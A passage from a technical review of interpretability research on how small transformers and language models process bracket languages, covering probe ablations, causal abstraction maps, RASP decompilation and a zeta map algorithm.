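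The perfect recovery was guaranteed, as Sharma and colleagues note. After the last attention step, only that vector affects the prediction at that position. The informative result is the failure before the second layer's attention, which shows that the type had not yet reached the position. The experiment cannot show where the network represents depth, because the original and changed strings have the same depth at every position, and copying a vector from one run to the other does not change it.

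### Removing depth after the search

Sharma and colleagues removed each variable much as Singh did, by subtracting the probe's directions from the activations. Removing depth did not affect accuracy in the harder languages. To test tree distance, they removed 2 to 32 of the 64 dimensions on Dyck-(20,10) and compared the result with removing random subspaces of the same size. The table shows the average fall in long-distance accuracy.

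| Dimensions removed | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Random directions matter more than the chosen ones, likely because the output layer needs the bracket type and the network probably spreads its 20 types over many directions. A random subspace overlaps a little with all of these. But the distance probe was trained to predict a quantity that does not depend on bracket type. A direction that separates `(` from `[` would only add errors to its predictions, so training steers the probe away from the directions that the output layer needs. If this explanation is right, the comparison shows that the distance subspace contains little information about bracket type, but the network may still have used distance.

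It is harder to explain why removing two random dimensions out of 64 reduced accuracy by a fifth, since they contain on average only 3 per cent of a vector's squared length. Singh removed single random directions from vectors of the same size in Shuffle-k transformers and found no effect.

The effect of removing depth depends on when it is removed. In the search that Yao and colleagues designed, the second layer's attention uses depth to find the top of the stack. After that, the choice of closing bracket no longer depends on depth. Removing depth before this step would therefore disrupt the search, but removing it afterwards would not change the choice.

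The appendix indicates that Sharma and colleagues removed the depth information only after the network would have finished any search by depth. It describes probes trained on the output of the final block, and random subspaces removed from "the same layer" as the probe's. If they did remove it that late, even a network that searched by depth perfectly would have passed their test for not needing depth.

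The score adds to the problem because long-distance accuracy doesn't measure every prediction that depends on depth. After the search, depth still determines whether the string may end and whether another bracket may open, and the score covers neither. Singh's score, by contrast, includes a decision that depends on depth, since a Shuffle-k network has to decide at the output whether each depth is zero. This explains why accuracy collapsed when Singh removed depth, also at the last stage, and re-ran only the output layer.

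Sharma and colleagues also tried to remove the stack top from the final activations. This had a much smaller effect than blocking the attention link. They infer that the network uses the stack top in its attention pattern and not in the activations. But the output layer reads only the final vector, not the attention pattern, so the bracket type must be in that vector, and the removal must have left enough of it behind. If this kind of removal can miss a variable that the output certainly uses, a null result for depth is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use depth.

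### Depth in the queries and keys

Another experiment in the appendix, on the earlier stage, favours the search by depth. Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the second layer's queries and keys, the vectors that determine where it attends, and recomputed the attention. The attention weight on the stack top, normally at least 0.98, fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.82 with 16 and by 0.89 with 32. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also caused a large fall. Keeping only these directions was harmful too, so the search needs other information.

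Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the decodable information. Their statement that depth is not causally necessary therefore applies only to the stage after the search.

The experiment still doesn't establish that the network searches by depth. Sharma and colleagues report no random control for this experiment, although random removals did great damage in their other tests. The probe's directions come from the second layer's output, and depth may lie along different directions in the vectors that enter that layer. The number of dimensions also suggests that the directions came from the distance probe, because a linear regression predicting a single number has only one direction. Depth is related to distance, since it is in effect a symbol's distance from the root of the tree, but removing the distance directions is not a clean test of whether the network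 uses depth.

A better test would train a depth probe on the first layer's output, swap the depth it finds between two runs and check whether attention moves to a bracket at the new depth. Without such a test, the evidence supports the use of only one variable of the pushdown automaton, the type of the bracket on top of the stack. The second layer's attention carries this type to the position where the network makes its prediction, and the output depends on it from then on. Attention plausibly uses depth to find that bracket, especially since Friedman and colleagues saw depth in the queries and keys of similar networks. None of these experiments shows that the network has a store it pushes to and pops from.

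### Subject–verb agreement

Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on a small artificial version of English. Each sentence has one subject, up to three prepositional phrases whose nouns may be singular or plural, and a final marker where the network must choose a singular or plural verb. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key". Four networks of the same design reached 99.2 to 99.4 per cent accuracy regardless of how many phrases separated the subject from the verb.

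In three of the four networks, blocking the second-layer link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also got some of the information through the first layer, so destroying its accuracy required blocking the link in both layers. A researcher who tested only the second layer of this network could have wrongly concluded that it did not depend on attention to the subject. The place to intervene depended on the random seed, as it did for the Dyck network that specialised in its first layer.

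The agreement task supports the result about attention better than the result about decodable but unused variables. The unused variable here is the number of prepositional phrases. A probe could decode it from familiar sentences but failed badly on unfamiliar ones, and Sharma and colleagues don't report trying to remove it. It is also a poor analogue of depth, because depth can identify the matching bracket but the number of phrases doesn't identify the subject.

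### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Unlike blocking a link, swapping depth between runs requires a trained probe or map to find the variable. Researchers usually train a map, such as the rotations that Grant and colleagues used. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a test can become meaningless if the map is too flexible.

They prove that, with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. The result covers the interventions researchers normally perform, which use values from other inputs.

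A bracket classifier shows roughly why this is possible. If every string produces different activations, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the string from them, calculate its depth and store the depth in one coordinate. The experimenter replaces that coordinate with its value from another string. The inverse map then selects activations that make the network give the answer a depth counter would give. The swap succeeds even if the network never counts, because the map calculates the depth.

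Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find maps of this kind. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Swaps of this variable using a flexible non-linear map succeeded 100 per cent of the time in Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also succeeded in trained models too small to learn it. In a separate task, judging whether pairs of vectors are equal, swaps succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in small networks with random weights.

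There is a good case for restricting the maps to rotations, because a rotation, unlike a flexible non-linear map, cannot compute depth from a code that only identifies the string. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, swaps with linear maps became more successful as the model learned the task, and were nearly perfect only after full training. Swaps with an eight-layer non-linear map were nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. The restriction would still allow a code like that of Yao and colleagues, which places each depth at a different angle, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the angles.

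A drawback of using only linear maps is that some networks may store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is linearly encoded, and otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Testing the map on unfamiliar material is a useful safeguard. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. For brackets, a researcher could fit the map on some combinations of bracket type and depth and test it on others.

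Even linear maps can be misleading. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes how a map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some feature and another that changes the output. The feature then appears to control the output. In the language model Pythia-1b, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map under which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

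A less artificial example is the carried digit in two-digit addition. If Llama-3.1-8B stores a carry for 27 + 64, replacing it with the absent carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions could. Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, which suggests normal addition did not depend on them. This is strong evidence but not proof because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model can sometimes compensate for a removal. They also prove that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

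Such an illusion could arise in the bracket networks of Sharma and colleagues. Their final activations carry some information about depth that the choice of closing bracket does not seem to need, and they also contain directions that do affect the choice. A linear map fitted to these activations could combine the two and make depth appear to select the bracket at the output. An experiment on the queries and keys should therefore also check that normal attention depends on the directions the map finds.

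### Closing brackets in language models

These small transformers were trained only on brackets, whereas language models learn to close brackets along with everything else. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) found that many parts of a language model contribute competing answers. The paper studied seven older models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A typical prompt contains the comment `#print the string 454`, followed by `print(str(str(454`, and the model has to add `)))`. All the models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model must choose the right one.

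Every model was at least 99 per cent accurate when the answer was one or two parentheses. The table shows their accuracy when it was three or four. It also shows how many attention heads favoured the right token at least 70 per cent of the time, with separate counts for heads that did so for only one of the four answers and heads that did so for several.

| Model | Three | Four | Heads good at one answer | Heads good at several |
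|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 |

Rai and colleagues call the mechanisms behind the more general heads "sound" and the others "faulty". To measure a head's preference, they converted its output directly into scores for the four tokens. One head in CodeLlama's second-to-last layer was almost perfect on all four answers, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent. The correct answer was therefore available inside the model, but other components sometimes outweighed it.

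Feedforward neurons were even more specialised. In CodeLlama, 852 neurons worked well for one answer and only six worked well for two. One of the six raises the score of `)` when its activation is negative and the scores of both `)))` and `))))` when it is positive, so it also promotes the wrong answer `)))` on prompts that need four parentheses. Such a neuron can work well for at most two of the four answers, because its activation can only be positive or negative.

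To test whether interference caused the errors, Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from zero to about 100 per cent. Accuracy on one and two parentheses remained almost perfect, so the change did not simply favour longer answers. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100 per cent on every answer, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses, a failure that Rai and colleagues could not explain.

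This is good evidence that the models contain components that can produce the right answer, but it doesn't identify a single mechanism that each model normally relies on. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100 per cent accuracy. The method also assumes that components add their contributions to the final scores, so it could overlook components that suppress the contributions of others.

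Rai and colleagues acknowledge that artificial prompts may have exaggerated the improvement. Each answer has only one template, in which only the number inside the parentheses changes. The parentheses are all of one type and all open before any close. Even the head that was right on all four answers may therefore only distinguish four familiar phrases. A finite-state machine that recognised those phrases would also get every answer right.

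## Programs read off trained transformers

Researchers usually start with an algorithm and test whether a trained transformer follows it. The experiments on recurrent networks instead extracted automata from the trained networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from trained transformers. L* builds an automaton from a network's outputs, whereas this method rewrites the network's weights as a program and then shortens it.

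### The RASP language

Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP in 2021 as a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Huang and colleagues use a dialect called D-RASP, which has four main operations:

- `select` gives every pair of positions a score, as attention does.
- `aggregate` uses the scores to average a variable over the current and earlier positions.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function to each position separately, as a feedforward layer does.
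- `project` converts a variable into scores for the possible next symbols.

A program starts with two variables, `token` for the symbol at each position and `pos` for the position itself. Each is a list of zeros with a single 1. When position i looks back at position s, the score is

q(i)^T A k(s)

where q and k are variables and A is a matrix. If both variables are `token` and A is the identity matrix, the score is 1 when the two symbols are equal and 0 otherwise. If both are `pos` and A is the identity matrix shifted by one place, each position picks out the one before it. If a program gives `aggregate` no scores, every position gets the same weight, as in C-RASP.

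### From weights to a program

The method has three steps.

1. **Rewriting.** The vector at each position of a transformer is a sum of contributions that have taken different paths through the layers. Huang and colleagues give each path its own variable. In a network with one layer and one head, the query and the key each have a symbol part and a position part, so the attention score splits into four `select` lines. Two averages, one feedforward function, five projections and the final prediction bring the program to 13 lines.
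2. **Pruning.** They train a gate for every connection, with a penalty for open gates and another for changing the network's output. Closing a gate replaces a variable with a constant. Lines that no longer affect the output disappear.
3. **Simplifying.** They try to replace each remaining matrix and feedforward function with a simple one from a library, such as the identity matrix. If nothing in the library fits a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers so that a person can read it.

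The rewriting is exact only if layer normalization is linear, but layer normalization normally divides each vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the paths at once. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant and check whether the network still gives the same answers.

Pruning is essential because the number of lines grows very quickly with depth. A one-layer network with four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network with four heads becomes one of 16,201,616. Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the longer program by first pruning whole groups of lines. When the task was to find the most frequent letter in a string, the programs for both networks shrank to equivalent programs of three lines.

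A program counts as faithful if, on at least 90 per cent of test strings, it makes the same prediction as the network at every scored position. This is much stricter than requiring the same predictions at 90 per cent of positions.

Match accuracy compares only outputs, however, so it is behavioural evidence. The pruning connects the program to the network's own computation by showing that the remaining paths are enough to produce the answers. This connection is weaker than in an ordinary intervention because Huang and colleagues train the replacement constants, and often new feedforward functions, to reproduce the original outputs.

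### Programs for depth-limited brackets

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols to predict the legal next symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 150. Four of the languages had one bracket type and a depth limit. The shortest bracket program came from a one-layer network for Dyck-(1,4). It averages `token` with equal weights, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker in the string so far. One function then applies three rules:

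- An opening bracket is legal if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share.
- A closing bracket is legal if the share of opening brackets is larger than that of closing brackets.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

The marker occurs once, so the program uses its share as the unit for measuring depth. An averaging head needs such a unit to apply a depth limit, and this network learned one in training. The unit shrinks as the string grows, to less than 0.7 per cent after 150 brackets, and the network's accuracy fell from 100 per cent on strings of up to 100 symbols to 98.3 per cent on strings of 101 to 150.

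The program for Dyck-(1,2) is longer, although the language is simpler. It came from a network with one layer, one head and 16 numbers per position. The network's score on the task and the program's match to the network were both 1.00. The program's nine lines work roughly as follows.

1. The first two lines average `token`, but with unequal weights for opening and closing brackets.
2. The third line applies a function to the weighted shares, much like the one in the Dyck-(1,4) program.
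3. The next five lines add up scores from that function, from the weighted shares themselves, from the current symbol (twice) and from a constant that favours opening brackets.
4. The last line turns the total for each symbol into a verdict on whether it is legal.

The unequal weights do no harm in principle, because a later step can undo them. Suppose that a closing bracket gets twice the weight of an opening bracket or the marker. (These weights are only an illustration, and in the real program they can also depend on the current symbol.) On `(())` the shares are:

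| Symbol read | Opening share | Closing share | Marker share | Depth | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | `(`, end |
| `(` | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | `(`, `)` |
| `(` | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 | `)` |
| `)` | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1 | `(`, `)` |
| `)` | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 0 | `(`, end |

After the third bracket, the opening and closing shares are equal, although one bracket is still open. Halving the closing share and subtracting it from the opening share gives 2/5 − 1/5 = 1/5, which is one marker share, so the depth is 1. Huang and colleagues connect the unequal weights with the work of Wen and colleagues, whose balance condition also permits unequal attention if the value vectors compensate for it.

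The current symbol makes the decision easier. After an opening bracket, a closing bracket is always legal and the string cannot end, so the program needs the shares only to determine whether another opening bracket is legal. After a closing bracket, an opening bracket is always legal, and the program needs the shares only to distinguish depth 0 from depth 1. This probably explains why the program uses the current symbol directly.

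The program decides by comparing counts, but it is neither a finite-state machine nor a counter machine. Like any averaging head, it recomputes the shares at every position and carries no state or count forward. If a researcher swapped the shares at position 3 for those from another string, only the prediction at position 3 would change, whereas changing the state or count in either machine could also affect later predictions. The program should also differ from the automaton for Dyck-(1,2) on strings that exceed the depth limit. After `(((`, the automaton stays in its reject state permanently. If the program's rule holds for such strings, one closing bracket would bring the depth back to 2, and the program would continue predicting as usual.

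The Dyck-(1,12) program has 14 lines and comes from a four-layer network. Two of its functions check whether brackets balance, and the second corrects some of the first one's mistakes. For example, after a single opening bracket, the first function lowers the score of another opening bracket and the second raises it. The length of a program therefore depends heavily on the particular network and is a poor measure of how hard the language is.

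### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues tested transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 finite-state languages. Networks generalised to longer strings on eight of the algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and copying strings without repeated symbols, and decompilation produced programs for all eight. On parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols, no network generalised and decompilation failed.

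On the finite-state languages, 14 networks generalised, and nine of them yielded programs. The three networks that did not generalise, those for Tomita grammars 3, 5 and 6, yielded none. The table shows seven of the successes.

| Language | Lines | What the program uses | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| only 1's | 1 | a constant | 1.00 |
| `10` repeated | 2 | current symbol | 1.00 |
| a's, then b's, c's, d's and e's | 2 | current symbol | 1.00 |
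| an even number of a's and nothing else | 5 | positions of the marker and the current symbol | 1.00 |
| Dyck-(1,4) | 4 | shares | 0.99 |
| Dyck-(1,2) | 9 | weighted shares, current symbol | 1.00 |
| Dyck-(1,12) | 14 | equal and weighted shares, positions | 0.99 |

In the second and third languages, the current symbol identifies the automaton's state, so the program amounts to the automaton's table. In the fourth, the program finds the start marker and checks whether the current position is an even number of places after it, rather than alternating between the automaton's two states. This works only because every symbol in the string is an a. Tomita grammar 5, where the network has to count two symbols separately, was one of the failures.

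Generalization and decompilation are linked, but less closely than these totals suggest. Five networks generalized perfectly but still needed normal layer normalization. One was the network for Dyck-(1,3). Networks for a lower and a higher depth limit did not have this problem, so its failure is weak evidence that it learned a different algorithm. Conversely, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, and at least three of these networks yielded programs despite scoring below 90 per cent accuracy on the longest strings.

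Some of the failures may come from how the method defines a match. A program has to reproduce the network's answers on strings of up to 150 symbols, including lengths at which a network that does not generalise behaves erratically. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths and poor beyond them, and required a match only up to 50 symbols. Three could then be decompiled. The other three were still almost impossible to match, which is better evidence than the 150-symbol test that they had no simple program even at the lengths where they were accurate.

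### What the method leaves to people

All the networks were small, with at most four layers and 256 numbers per position. For each task, Huang and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings and kept the network that generalised best, so the results come from favourable cases. They do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, though they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

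The networks also used a learned vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does. Most current language models encode position differently. The program for even numbers of a's depends directly on the learned vectors, so it could not work at positions without one.

People chose the primitives in the library. One of them compares the shares of 0's and 1's, which nearly solves the task of finding the more common bit. Even so, the library covered only 34 per cent of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30 per cent of the projections and 19 per cent of the feedforward functions. A person has to interpret the rest. For example, the researchers inferred the three rules for Dyck-(1,4) from how an unexplained function responded to sample inputs. Primitives can also make a program less faithful. They lowered match accuracy from 0.92 to 0.80 in one program for three interleaved majority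 tasks, and from 0.94 to 0.86 in one for counting.

Different seeds often led to the same program. On both the most-frequent-letter task and its two-symbol version, all ten networks gave the same program, although pruning had left several different sets of connections. Huang and colleagues did not repeat this test on brackets, where Wen and colleagues found widely varying attention patterns.

None of the tasks had more than one bracket type, so the method is untested on languages that require tracking the order of the open brackets. Layer normalization could be an obstacle there. In the search by depth that Yao and colleagues designed, layer normalization removes the effect of position from the depth code, which multiplying by a constant could not do. A network that carried out this search as designed might therefore be hard to decompile even though its algorithm is short.

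### An algorithm for the zeta map

*From Black Box to Bijection* (Huang, Jackson and Lee, 2025) and *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Huang, Jackson and Lee, 2026) study another bracket task, the zeta map. In both studies, people rather than software derived the algorithm from the network. (Their first author, Xiaoyu Huang, is not Xinting Huang, who led the decompilation study.) The zeta map turns each balanced string of one bracket type into another of the same length, and no two strings give the same result. Mathematicians use it to connect two formulas for the q,t-Catalan numbers, a family of polynomials that refine the count of balanced strings.

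Both studies analyse the same small transformer, with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one attention head. The encoder reads all 26 brackets of the input, and the decoder writes the output one bracket at a time while attending to the encoder's vectors. The data were all 742,900 balanced strings of 26 brackets, and the network learned the mapping from input to output perfectly or almost perfectly.

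The decoder's attention followed three patterns. When it wrote the first bracket, it attended to the positions of greatest depth. It almost never attended to opening brackets. Later, its attention often moved from one closing bracket to the next one on the right, where the depth is one lower. These patterns suggested an algorithm that the researchers call the scaffolding map. It starts from the peaks, the places where an opening bracket is followed at once by a closing one, and works down from the greatest depth. From each peak, one marker moves left through the opening brackets and another moves right through the closing ones. At each depth, the algorithm writes out the brackets it has reached, from right to left. On `(()())`, where the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, it gives:

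| Depth | Positions, right to left | Written |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | `((` |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | `))(` |
| 0 | 6 | `)` |

The output is `(())()`. Each marker drops one level per step, so it reaches a bracket when the algorithm reaches that bracket's depth. The result is therefore the same as sorting the brackets by depth and breaking ties from right to left. The algorithm closely resembles the older sweep map, which also reads off brackets level by level. In 2025, Huang and colleagues acknowledged the resemblance and called the use of peaks the main difference.

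The 2025 study stated without proof that the scaffolding map is equivalent to the zeta map. In 2026, Huang and colleagues proved that the two agree once the zeta map's output is read backwards with the bracket directions swapped. The software that generated the training data used this reversed convention. The proof establishes that the algorithm is correct, but it is not evidence that the network runs it.

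Blocking the decoder's attention to opening brackets lowered accuracy by only 1.5 per cent in the 2025 study, and the loss was also negligible in the 2026 study. This confirms that the decoder hardly needs to look at those positions, but it does not fit the algorithm well, since half of the markers travel through opening brackets. The 2026 study argues that the encoder has not stored the missing information at the closing brackets. Blocking the decoder's attention cannot show this, because the encoder can still move information there before the decoder reads it.

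The 2025 study reported that the encoder computes depth but gave no figure. In the 2026 study, a linear probe for depth was 84 per cent accurate. The researchers did not change the depth in either study to see whether the order of the output changed with it. In 2025 they wrote that the network appeared to carry out the algorithm implicitly. By 2026 they said it runs a "fuzzy" version, citing the imperfect probe, and noted that small networks can reach different solutions from different random seeds.
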